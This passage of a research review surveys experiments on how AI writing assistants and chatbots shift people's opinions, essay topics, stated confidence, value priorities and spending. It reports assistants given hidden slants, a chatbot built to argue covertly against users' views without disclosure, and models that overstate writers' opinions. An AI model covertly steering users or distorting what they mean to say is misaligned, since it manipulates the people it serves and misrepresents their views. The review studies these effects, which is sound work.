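Research on the "saying-is-believing" effect also suggests that the act of writing can itself shift views. In a 1978 experiment by Tory Higgins and William Rholes, participants read an ambiguous description of a person and then described that person to someone who supposedly liked or disliked them. Participants adjusted their descriptions to suit the audience, and later remembered the person in line with what they had written. The effect disappeared among participants who expected to write a description but never did. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025) confirmed the basic effect in China. It also cites work by Alexander Todorov suggesting that people correct for an audience's attitude if they learn of it too directly. By analogy, writers who were told about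 an assistant's bias should have corrected for it, but they did not.

Biased scanning seems to fit the co-writing results best. It explains why people who accepted no suggestions still shifted, since they had to read one side's arguments to reject them. It also explains why a warning wouldn't help much, because people still remember an argument after learning that its source is biased. Bhat and colleagues' interviews are consistent with this. Suggestions often arrived before writers had finished thinking of their own ideas, so much of their work became judging the assistant's. But this interpretation was made after the fact, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

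If biased scanning is the main cause, co-writing works much like emphasis framing, by changing which considerations are on a person's mind when they give their opinion. Its effects might then fade within days, as some framing effects do.

### Objections to the experiments

Demand effects could explain some of the shift, but only about 14% of participants in the 2023 study suspected that it was about the assistant's effect on opinions. Most of the others thought it was about views on social media or the use of writing tools. In 2026, the researchers also hid their main questions among unrelated ones. Participants who were warned that the assistant was biased shifted as much as the others, even though the warning gave them a good reason to show independence. This is further evidence against a demand effect.

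A related problem, which is harder to dismiss, is that people who have just written that social media harms society may say so again in a survey to avoid contradicting themselves, without having changed their minds. Williams-Ceci lists this as one possible mechanism, in which people consciously adjust the attitude they report to match their essay. This mechanism can't easily explain the shift among participants who accepted no suggestions, unless the suggestions influenced what those people wrote in their own words.

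The timing of the survey makes both problems worse. Participants in both studies answered it in the same session as the writing task, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts. In their ethics discussion, Jakesch and colleagues judged that the shift was probably temporary and no larger than those people ordinarily undergo from advertising. They add that people use real assistants repeatedly, which could sustain or increase the effect. Dolan notes that the 2026 experiments also leave this open.

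Critics can also point out that Jakesch and colleagues never asked participants for their opinion before the writing task. The researchers feared that people who had stated a view would feel bound to defend it. They asked afterwards what participants had believed beforehand, and the assistant had influenced those answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people seem to have remembered their old opinion as closer to the assistant's than it had been.

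Random assignment keeps the comparison between the groups fair despite this flaw. But the flaw weakens any result that divides people by whether the assistant agreed with them, including the finding that 10% of one group and 30% of the other noticed its bias. The second experiment in 2026 recorded opinions weeks in advance and found the same kind of shift.

The assistants were far more one-sided than ordinary ones. Independent judges rated a sample of GPT-3's suggestions and found that 86% of the full sentences supported the intended side and 8% were balanced. At most 6% can have supported the other side, so the assistant's lean was at least 80 percentage points. An ordinary assistant might favour one side in 55% of its suggestions and the other in 45%, a lean of 10 points. If the effect is proportional to the lean, which nobody has tested, such an assistant would shift opinions by about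 0.025 standard deviations, enough to change the answer of roughly 1 person in 100 on an evenly divided question. The effect of a milder slant might be smaller than this because balanced suggestions remind people of both sides, or larger because people are even less likely to notice the slant.

Naaman argues in Cornell's release that deliberate bias has become much more plausible since the team began its work. That makes the experiments a realistic test of what a developer or government could do on purpose. They remain weak evidence about accidental defaults, which account for most of the worry about AI advisers.

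Perhaps the most serious weakness is that one group of researchers produced all the evidence that co-writing shifts opinions. Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman worked on both studies, and Bhat and colleagues' later analysis used the same experimental platform. No independent team appears to have published a replication attempt, successful or failed. The group made its results more credible by publishing the data and analysis code from 2023 and preregistering the 2026 experiments, which tested new topics and newer models. Vaidis and colleagues' experiment also independently supports the general idea that writing for one side moves opinions towards it. But a shared platform and similar designs can produce the same error in both studies, which only other teams can rule out.

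### A hidden route to an ordinary outcome

Jakesch and colleagues' term "latent persuasion" is apt because they were still measuring persuasion. Both studies relied on stated opinions, as the persuasion experiments did, so their results don't show that attitude surveys measure the wrong thing. They suggest that skeptics who think only of chatbots that openly argue have overlooked another way opinions can change, which a warning may not block. The eight-week experiment on stealth persuasion tested a related form of influence and found little effect.

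In the 2023 experiment, the assistant's effect on the posts people wrote was more than twice its effect on their opinions. A survey of the official's views on congestion charges would measure only the effect on opinions. It would miss any effect on the memo, which the council reads before voting.

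## How writing assistants change what people write about

Some researchers have measured how writing assistants change a text, whether or not the writer's opinion changes. They found that assistants affect which topics people raise, how sure they sound, and sometimes whether they take a side.

Bhat and colleagues, who describe writing assistants as agenda-setting technologies, studied the topics people write about when using them. They interviewed 19 people, who wrote about social media with an opinionated assistant in much the same task as in Jakesch and colleagues' 2023 experiment. They also reanalysed that experiment's published logs, which recorded every suggestion and edit. After they removed incomplete and unusual sessions, 1,291 remained, including 829 with an assistant.

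### From suggestion to text

Bhat and colleagues divide writing with an assistant into three steps. In the first, attention capture, a suggestion that appears when the writer pauses draws their attention away from their own half-formed ideas. One interviewee complained, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing".

The logs support this account. On average, people took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds. The researchers calculated that this would have been only 72 seconds if people had paused as the control group did. People probably spent the difference, about 40 seconds of a four-minute task, reading and judging the assistant's ideas.

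The second step is agreement-governed inclusion, in which writers keep a suggestion if they agree with it, or at least don't disagree. This is an easier test to pass than whether the suggestion is what they wanted to say. One interviewee had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The assistant's suggestions covered fake news, mental health and harassment, and the interviewee accepted these points because they "weren't wrong". Writers can therefore agree with every sentence of a text that covers topics they would not have chosen to discuss.

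In the third step, post-hoc personalisation, writers adapt the suggestion after accepting it. One writer accepted a sentence about social media connecting people all over the world, then added personal experience to explain how. Others shortened sentences or swapped in words they use more often. These edits mostly kept the main idea, so the finished text sounded like the writer even where the idea came from the assistant.

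A suggestion can also set the topic even when the writer rejects it. Two interviewees who disagreed with their assistant said its suggestions made them want to argue back, and a writer has to mention a point to rebut it. Another interviewee rejected a suggestion and then wrote a personal version of the same idea. In the traffic example, the official might delete a suggested sentence saying a congestion charge punishes motorists and write a paragraph explaining why it doesn't. The memo would then discuss the burden on motorists, which the official may not have planned to mention.

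### How closely topics follow suggestions

To test this on the logs, Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the suggestions and the participants' writing into 20 topics, such as loneliness or staying in touch with friends. They then compared the topics each person saw with those they wrote about. If the assistant made at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were 3.97 times as high as when it made none. In the text that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

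Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 in 100 people would write about loneliness without a suggestion, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying 0.25 by 3.97 gives odds of about 1, or 50 in 100 people. Multiplying 0.25 by 1.65 gives 0.41, or about 29 in 100. Each suggestion on a topic was also associated with about 4.4 extra words on that topic, nearly 2 of which the writers typed themselves.

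These figures are correlations, and they probably overstate the assistant's influence. The assistant continued whatever the participant had just written, so someone who began a sentence about loneliness was likely to get a suggestion about loneliness. Some topics are also so obvious that people and language models are both likely to produce them. Bhat and colleagues' calculation used only whether a topic was suggested and whether it appeared in the writing, so it can't separate these explanations from influence. The 1.65 figure also doesn't isolate rejected suggestions, because it includes people who accepted one suggestion on a topic and then typed more about it. The evidence that rejected suggestions set the topic comes mainly from the interviews.

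Random assignment provides firmer evidence. People given the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and people given the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone. The assistants therefore changed what people wrote about, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the topics they raised from the effect of the opinions they expressed. An assistant told to criticise social media has to bring up its harms.

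An earlier experiment avoided that problem by biasing the assistant towards certain topics rather than an opinion. Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, had 200 people introduce themselves to potential guests on a home-sharing site and analysed 192 of the introductions. The researchers trained three versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on sentences from Airbnb hosts' profiles, so that each version tended to suggest one kind of topic. Participants did not know which version they had.

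| Topic the assistant favoured | Words about hobbies and interests | Words about work and education | Words about hosting guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 19.6 | 5.6 | 37.5 |
| Work and education | 7.3 | 14.3 | 28.8 |
| Hosting guests | 10.2 | 6.2 | 40.7 |

People wrote at least twice as much about their jobs when the assistant favoured work as when it favoured something else, and nearly twice as much, or more, about their hobbies when it favoured hobbies. After Poddar and colleagues accounted for how many suggested words people had accepted, texts written with the hobby and work versions still differed by about 10 words on each of these topics. This is further evidence that suggestions influence what people type themselves.

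The effect on hosting was weaker. Poddar and colleagues think this is because the task called for writing about hosting, so everyone wrote a lot about it anyway. If that is right, an assistant has most influence over topics that the task leaves open. A memo answering the official's question will certainly be about traffic, but it may or may not mention air quality.

The study was small, and the two researchers who sorted the sentences into topics knew which assistant each person had used. Even so, it is the most direct test of agenda-setting by a writing assistant described here, because the assistant did not argue for a position.

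### Text that sounds surer than its author

Researchers built a slant into the assistants in these experiments, so the results don't show what ordinary assistants do by default. *IssueBench* (2025) provides about 2.5 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues for measuring whether a model consistently favours one side. An assistant can also change a text without favouring a side, by expressing the writer's opinion differently from how the writer would.

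Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), a separate team from the co-writing experiments, tested this with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. Across several studies, they recruited 2,939 writers in the UK and had 11,091 other people rate the texts.

In the main study, each writer considered three political proposals, such as compulsory Covid vaccination. For each proposal, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A model then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph. The researchers told writers to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but writers edited it only 23% of the time, and their changes were usually very small. Writers preferred the AI version to their own paragraph 63% of the time when choosing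 which to use to explain their opinion to someone.

To readers who did not know where the paragraphs came from, the same writers seemed more extreme in their opinions with AI than without it, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. They also seemed clearer, better informed and less angry. All three models changed readers' impressions in much the same ways. The changes were smaller, but still present, when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

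Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' answers to the same questions, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This suggests that the AI did more than help people say what they meant, although about half of those who preferred the AI paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

The increase in confidence was about 18 points for writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure, and less than 3 for those who already sounded confident. If this carries over to memos, a council will find it harder to tell which officials have doubts. An official could remain unsure about a congestion charge after consulting an assistant and still send the council a confident recommendation.

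### Why writers accept the change

Most writers said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. To find out whether they accepted the text because they hadn't noticed it doing this, Röttger and colleagues showed a warning to some of a new group of 669 writers. One version said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. Writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two paragraphs. The warning had no detectable effect on how often they edited or which paragraph they preferred. Fewer than 200 people saw each version, so the study could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one.

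The researchers then tried to make the assistant preserve the writer's stance. A 113-word instruction to do so made little difference. Choosing among several drafts worked better. They trained two models on readers' ratings, one to predict how a draft would come across and the other to predict how the writer's own paragraph would. The assistant produced ten drafts, and the system picked the one that best matched the writer's predicted stance, with a heavier penalty for drafts that seemed too extreme. This reduced the extremity effect by 55%, from 7.4 points to 3.4, without changing the assistant itself.

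Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own 49% of the time with the fix, compared with 59% without it. Readers tend to see people who sound confident and clear as more extreme, so the drafts that seemed less extreme also seemed less confident and clear, qualities writers had valued.

Competition between developers may not limit an assistant's influence as much as skeptics argue. It may stop a developer from pushing a view that users dislike. But if users prefer text that overstates their opinions, a developer that corrects the overstatement could lose them to one that doesn't. This could affect a great deal of writing even if no company wanted it to.

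### What readers do with the text

Röttger and colleagues recruited another 8,798 readers to see whether the changed text influenced them. In one study, 802 people read paragraphs and decided how much of 20 pence to give each author. The researchers told them that the amount would triple and that the author could return some of it, so a larger gift meant more trust. On average, readers gave 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted.

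In the other study, 7,996 people rated political proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each one. AI-assisted paragraphs moved their opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people had written alone. The difference was 2.87 points for the pairs of paragraphs in which AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer most, and there was no detectable difference for pairs in which it had changed those impressions little.

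Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion itself makes the text more persuasive. That is plausible, but they also found that AI changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. The pairs with the most distortion therefore probably include many that compare a competent AI paragraph with a poor human one, and we would expect the competent one to be more persuasive anyway. A better test would show readers different AI versions of the same paragraph, such as one with the fix and one without.

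### Why other essays became more neutral

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite effect. They had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness; 45 wrote without AI and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. The researchers counted 27 of the 55 as heavy users because the model had generated much of their essay. Another AI model judged whether each essay argued that money leads to happiness, argued against that claim or stayed neutral.

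The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 40 in 100 essays written without AI were neutral, about 68 in 100 essays by heavy users would be. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as people who wrote without AI were with theirs.

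Both findings can be true because the tasks differed. Röttger and colleagues' writers had to take a position first. The model received it as a number, a list of reasons or a full paragraph, then expressed it more strongly than the writer had. Abdulhai and colleagues asked participants an open question, and some turned to the assistant before settling on an answer. An official who asks for a case in favour of a congestion charge may therefore get a memo firmer than their own view, while one who asks whether the town should have a charge may get a balanced memo that doesn't reflect a view they already held.

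The published conversations show how an essay could become neutral. One heavy user asked for ideas and got a list of ten. The second idea was that money matters most until people have met their basic needs, and the user then asked for an introduction making much the same point. The last was to speculate about universal basic income and automation, and the user ended the essay with a paragraph doing so. Another heavy user asked for an objective view, then a subjective one, then a combination of the two, which is close to asking for neutrality. Both essays cite the same 2010 study, which found that happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000.

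But users chose how much to rely on the assistant. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write for them, and their essays might have been neutral without it. The size of the effect is also very uncertain because there were only 27 heavy users.

Abdulhai and colleagues also studied editing, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions changed the meaning of their essays slightly, in various directions. Revisions by three AI models changed it more and in a common direction, which the researchers describe as towards supporting self-driving cars. When asked to correct grammar, one model changed a student's conclusion that America was not ready for such cars to say that the country was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently.

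This example may overstate how much the models change essays in everyday use, because they also had an expert's comments on each essay, some of them about its content. By one of the researchers' measures of meaning, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5-mini changed the essays about three times as much with those comments as without them. A model that only has to fix the grammar probably changes the meaning much less.

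### When the text changes and its author doesn't

These studies are some of the best evidence for the wrong-channel argument. An assistant can change which side effects the official's memo discusses and how certain the memo sounds, even if the official's attitude does not change.

Attitude surveys can still be useful. Röttger and colleagues used one to show that AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive, but they surveyed the people who read the text, not the people who wrote it. Skeptics who measure only the assistant's users leave out those readers. Surveying the council would still not reveal the effect of leaving an option out of the memo, because asking about the option would bring it to the council's attention.

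Arguably, an extra 1.41 points is not much, and participants in an online study have little reason to edit carefully. An official whose name is on a memo might take more trouble. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for evidence on this in peer reviews for ICLR, a major machine learning conference that uses the reviews to help decide which papers to accept. ICLR did not allow reviewers to generate reviews with AI, and senior colleagues could see reviewers' names. Detection software still classed 21% of the 2026 reviews as AI-generated.

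The researchers compared human and AI reviews of about 9,000 papers, with one of each per paper. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. The two sets of reviews also used different criteria. About 14% of human reviews listed a lack of clarity among the paper's main weaknesses, compared with about 6% of AI reviews. About 3% of human reviews and about 7% of AI reviews listed problems with scalability, meaning whether a method would still work on a larger scale.

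Since both kinds of review covered the same papers, differences between papers can't explain the gap. But the reviewers were different people, and those willing to break the rules may judge papers differently or read them less carefully. The detection software also makes mistakes. Still, if the AI caused even part of the difference, it changed the standards that a real institution applied. A reviewer who let AI write the whole report may never have formed an opinion of the paper for a survey to measure.

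The skeptics' case is stronger for people who use an assistant lightly. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, 28 participants generated little or none of their essay with AI, and some used it only for information or feedback. Their essays resembled those of people who wrote alone. This suggests officials can consult an assistant and keep control of a memo's content, as long as they write it themselves.

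That reassurance may not extend to the topics people write about. One of these light users asked the assistant how money leads to happiness and got a list that included basic needs, less stress, new experiences and freedom. The user discussed all four in the essay, in their own words. The researchers classed people by how much text the assistant wrote for them, which would not show where they got their ideas.

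## Experiments on ordinary answers and advice from AI

Many people ask an AI adviser a question, read the answer and make up their own minds, rather than having it write for them. Several research teams have tested whether such answers change people's opinions, priorities or choices. Some gave the AI a slant, while others used an ordinary product largely unmodified, which is a better test of the worry that an AI's default behaviour influences people.

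### Accurate summaries with a slant

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two historical events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a 1968 student campaign for universities to teach the histories of students of colour.

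The researchers randomly assigned participants to read about both events either on Wikipedia or in one of three versions written by GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. For the default version, they told the model only to write as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it a set of liberal or conservative opinions taken from survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. After each summary, participants answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

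| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries, written without any instruction to take a side, moved opinion half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations would change the answers of 5 or 6 people in 100.

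The default result is fragile, however. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they could not detect an effect of the default summaries in any group. Small groups often hide small effects, but here the evidence moderately favoured no effect over an effect in each group. A shift that is absent from every group can't be present in the whole sample, so the overall result needs a replication. The evidence for the liberal slant is stronger, since it moved all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative slant had a clear effect only on conservatives. The researchers suggest that the instruction to be conservative may have conflicted with the model's own leaning.

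Using Wikipedia as the baseline also limits what the experiment can show. If Wikipedia's accounts leaned slightly to the right, a fair summary would look liberal by comparison. Every group read a summary, so the experiment can't show whether the Wikipedia version changed readers' views. The comparison is still practical, because someone who asks a chatbot about an old strike might otherwise have looked it up on Wikipedia.

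Both events were left-wing protests that most readers had probably never heard of, so the summaries may have had more influence than an answer about abortion or taxes would. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, in a liberal way, even without being told to act as a historian. They did not test those summaries on readers, though, and other models may lean differently.

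Summaries by other models also change the tone of their sources. Alessa, Somane and colleagues tested five families of models in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* and found that their output changed the sentiment of the source material in about 26% of cases. This figure includes any change of tone, whether or not it favours a political side.

The shift in opinion is a little surprising because in the German news experiment by Anand and colleagues, a story about crime changed what readers believed about crime but not their attitudes to policing. Shu and colleagues' participants also answered questions one step removed from what they had read, but their answers did change. This may be because a full account of a strike has to explain who was at fault and why it mattered, which leaves far more room for emphasis than a headline does.

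In *AI's hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026), Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment can't test this, because participants gave their opinions immediately after reading two summaries.

### Chatbots that advise a mayor

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, used a much stronger slant and measured a choice as well as opinions. Hidden instructions told one chatbot to respond as a radical left-wing Democrat, another as a radical right-wing Republican and a third as a neutral citizen. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* reports 299 participants, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats.

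In the first experiment, participants rated their support for things few people know about, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a law on trade in wildlife. They discussed each topic with the chatbot and then rated their support again. In the second, they played a mayor with extra money to divide among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They chose a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then chose again.

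In both experiments, participants who talked to a slanted chatbot tended to move towards its side compared with those who talked to the neutral one, even when the chatbot's politics were the opposite of their own. People who knew more about AI moved somewhat less, but the correlation was weak, and they may also have differed in other ways.

The slanted chatbots often worked by framing, according to UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025). A conservative chatbot might turn a conversation about schools and welfare towards veterans and public safety. It could affect the budget without disputing anything the "mayor" believed about schools, because money spent on police can't also be spent on teachers.

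The budget task resembles the work of the city official who asks about traffic, since participants had to allocate money rather than report an attitude. But the money was imaginary, and participants had no voters or colleagues to answer to. The researchers also fixed the four recipients in advance, so the chatbot could not influence the choice by leaving one out. Each combination of the three chatbots and two parties had only about 50 people, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Few companies would tell an assistant to act like a radical of either party, so the experiment is best read as a test of what a developer could achieve on purpose.

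### The search engine precedent

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson had asked a similar question about search engines in 2015. They reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. In four of the experiments, Americans used a mock search engine to read about the candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Every group could open the same pages, but the order of the results differed by group, favouring one candidate, the other or neither.

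Biased rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and many participants showed no sign of noticing the bias. The percentage is easy to misread, because it measures growth in a candidate's support:

shift = (supporters after the search − supporters before) ÷ supporters before

If 50 of 100 people support a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, the shift is 20%, although support has risen by only 10 percentage points.

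In 2022 Epstein and colleagues extended this work to direct answers, which are closer to what an AI adviser gives. They tested answer boxes above search results and spoken replies from a mock voice assistant. Biased answers also moved votes in the mock election.

These experiments probably overstate what a search engine can do in a real campaign. The researchers chose an Australian election because Americans knew almost nothing about it, so nearly everyone was undecided. Participants had to research the candidates, and the mock search engine was their only source. The fifth experiment in the 2015 paper recruited undecided voters in India during a national election, who had already heard plenty about the candidates elsewhere, and the effect was smaller.

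A 2017 follow-up tested warnings that the ranking was biased. A simple warning cut the shift from 39% to 22%, and a more detailed one cut it to 14%. Warned participants spent more time on results further down the list. That remedy doesn't carry over easily to an AI adviser, which usually gives one answer with no lower-ranked alternatives. The lack of alternatives might also help explain why warnings had so little effect in the co-writing experiments.

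### Advice that takes no side

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested an assistant that lays out the considerations and leaves the decision to the user. A developer might choose this design in the hope of not influencing users. The study involved 200 American adults and used models from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families.

Each participant read three real dilemmas and wrote advice to the person facing each one. In one, a person had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner wanted to stay. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. Participants had no AI for the first and third dilemmas. For the second, 150 of them talked to one of the models for up to ten minutes. The models' instructions described them as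 a thinking partner, named no values and forbade recommendations. The other 50, the control group, instead read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled people with various values. The researchers combined the ratings into a measure of personal focus:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

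Each term is an average rating, and the multipliers are the numbers of questions averaged. Self-enhancement covers ambition and success, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. The researchers first subtracted each person's overall average, so that someone who rates everything highly doesn't appear to have strong priorities. A score of zero means personal and social values count equally.

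Participants started with a slightly more social than personal focus. After the conversation, personal focus rose more than in the control group for each model, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, on a scale derived from ratings of 1 to 6. These effects were 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, at least as large as the effect of the single overt conversation in the eight-week experiment. Participants rated ambition and success higher than before but did not report caring much less about other people.

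In the weighted-sum model, this is a change in weights, as in framing, so asking participants about the facts of a dilemma would not reveal it.

The cause of the shift is less certain than the shift itself. Participants in the conversation groups spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the control group did, and the models could raise new considerations, which the fixed text could not. Either difference might have contributed to the shift. No participants discussed the dilemma with a human, either. A friend who asks "but what does he want?" might have the same effect, in which case the shift comes from talking about a dilemma and has little to do with how developers train their models.

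Some evidence does suggest that the models influenced participants' advice. Replies from the same model to different people had a similarity of about 0.89 on a measure where 1 means identical in meaning, while the participants' own messages scored between 0.49 and 0.56. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference because every conversation began with the same scripted question, but it still suggests that people with different thoughts received much the same answer. Participants' advice also shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with another person's conversation about the same dilemma.

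Rahman and colleagues did not score which course of action participants recommended, so the experiment can't show that the new priorities changed anyone's advice. Participants' written advice did not become detectably more alike.

The shift was brief, and after the third dilemma the conversation groups no longer differed reliably from the control group. About a third of the gap closed because the control group's personal focus had risen, and the rest because the conversation groups' had fallen. The shift could still affect a decision made straight away, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that such conversations make people more ambitious over a lifetime.

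### Advice that changes spending

Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, studied how people act on their beliefs about inflation. Standard economic models predict that people will adjust their spending strongly when they expect inflation to change. If prices are about to rise, it can make sense to buy a car now. In practice the response is weak, and Gorodnichenko and Heil suspected that many households have a view about inflation but don't know how to act on it.

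In July 2026, researchers recruited about 4,000 Americans and randomly divided them into four groups. One group saw the actual rate of past inflation. Another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third group did both, and the control group did neither. This design lets the researchers change people's expectations separately from the advice they receive.

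A simple equation shows why that matters:

planned spending = a + b × expected inflation

The number a is what a household would plan to spend if it expected no inflation, and b, which economists call the pass-through, is how much its plans change for each extra percentage point of inflation it expects. Information about past inflation can change the household's expectation, and advice can change b.

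Suppose two households both expect inflation of 4%. One has had no advice and plans to buy a washing machine before the price goes up. The other has talked to an AI that recommended saving money, and it decides to keep the old machine. A survey of their expectations would find no difference between them, although they are about to do opposite things. (This example is invented, but it follows the logic of the design.)

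Participants mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. Gorodnichenko and Heil found that the advice changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But the conversation barely changed how uncertain people were about inflation, how they explained it, or how well they understood economic concepts.

This is the clearest case so far of influence that a survey of beliefs would miss, which is awkward for skeptics who rely on such surveys. Five minutes with an AI changed participants' behaviour but hardly moved the usual measures of their beliefs about inflation. In the co-writing experiments, by contrast, an assistant changed people's opinions as well as their text, though it changed the text more.

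Surveys can still be useful if they ask about more than what people think is true. The researchers also used one to ask about spending plans. Participants arguably did acquire a belief, that they ought to spend less, and a survey that asked about it would probably have detected the change.

People asked an adviser about their own money, and it told them to spend less. They could see the recommendation and reject it, so this wasn't hidden steering either. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes a diet without teaching the biochemistry isn't manipulating the patient. Advice is meant to help people act when they lack the time or knowledge to work everything out themselves.

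The advice would look more like steering if the AI had kept people from considering other sensible options. Gorodnichenko and Heil list several responses to higher inflation, including buying a car now, paying down a mortgage and moving savings out of a bank account. An assistant that immediately suggests cutting back may lead people to overlook these. But participants had asked about their budgets, and cutting back is an obvious answer. To separate the user's agenda from the assistant's, researchers could randomly assign some people an assistant that sets out all the main options before recommending one.

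Real trading records also suggest that AI advice can change behaviour. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied an investment platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. After investors began using it, they increased their investment in index funds, which spread money across many companies, by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. Baldinger estimates that this recovered 0.43 percentage points of the expected return they had been giving up by diversifying too little.

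Investors chose whether and when to use the assistant. Someone who has just decided to invest more carefully may be more likely to try it, and would have bought index funds anyway. Baldinger compares people who started at different times, which can remove only some of this problem. If the estimate is right, the assistant influenced people a good deal and most of them were better off for it.

Users also help to create the slant in the advice they get. For *AI Financial Advice*, a representative sample of people wrote their own requests for financial advice, and the researchers gave these to GPT-5.2. The model recommended different proportions of stocks to men and women. Two-thirds of the difference arose because men and women wrote different requests, and one-third came from labels that gave the user's gender. A developer could remove the third that came from labels by training the model to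 ignore gender, but the rest would remain even if the model treated identical requests identically.

### What changed, and where the tilt came from

These studies differ in what they measured and in whether the researchers added the tilt themselves:

| Study | Outcome | Source of the tilt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, default summaries | Opinion | The product | 0.14 standard deviations from Wikipedia |
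| Shu and colleagues, slanted summaries | Opinion | The researchers | 0.28 (liberal) and 0.13 (conservative) |
| Fisher and colleagues | Opinion and an imaginary budget | The researchers | Both moved towards the chatbot's side |
| Epstein and Robertson | Voting preference, mostly in a mock election | The researchers | Support for the favoured candidate grew by 20% or more |
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priority | The product, told to stay neutral | 0.37 to 0.51, gone by the next task |
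| Gorodnichenko and Heil | Spending | Apparently the product | Planned and actual spending changed |
| Baldinger | Investment | The product | 7.6 points towards index funds, without random assignment |

The AI products' own slants changed people's opinions by a small and uncertain amount and shifted their value priorities for a few minutes. These slants are the better evidence about the effects of accidental defaults. The two studies that found changes in real financial behaviour involved advice that people had asked for and could read for themselves.

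None of these experiments randomly varied which options an assistant left out and then recorded a real decision. Fisher and colleagues came close with the mayor's budget, but every participant could see all four spending options.

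## Field experiments over weeks of ordinary use

Most of the experiments on ordinary answers lasted minutes, but people consult a real assistant for months, mostly about things other than politics. Small influences might add up over that time, or everything else people hear might outweigh them. A few field experiments have followed people for weeks, one with a chatbot and others with social media feeds.

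### A chatbot that argued covertly

In a preregistered experiment, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that the researchers had built to argue against each person's existing view on an economic policy. It did so only when the topic came up naturally, and it did not reveal what it was doing. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did the same and then had a single conversation in which the AI argued openly.

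Eight weeks of covert arguing shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The third group makes the small result much more convincing. The open conversation moved opinion on the same policy a good deal, which shows that people's views were not too settled to change and that the survey was not too blunt to detect a change.

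The covert effect is small enough that it might be zero. If the three groups were about the same size and people's earlier answers accounted for half the variation in their later ones, the margin of error would be roughly ±0.06 standard deviations. The true effect could then be anywhere from zero to a little under 0.1. Even the top of that range is far below the effect of the open conversation.

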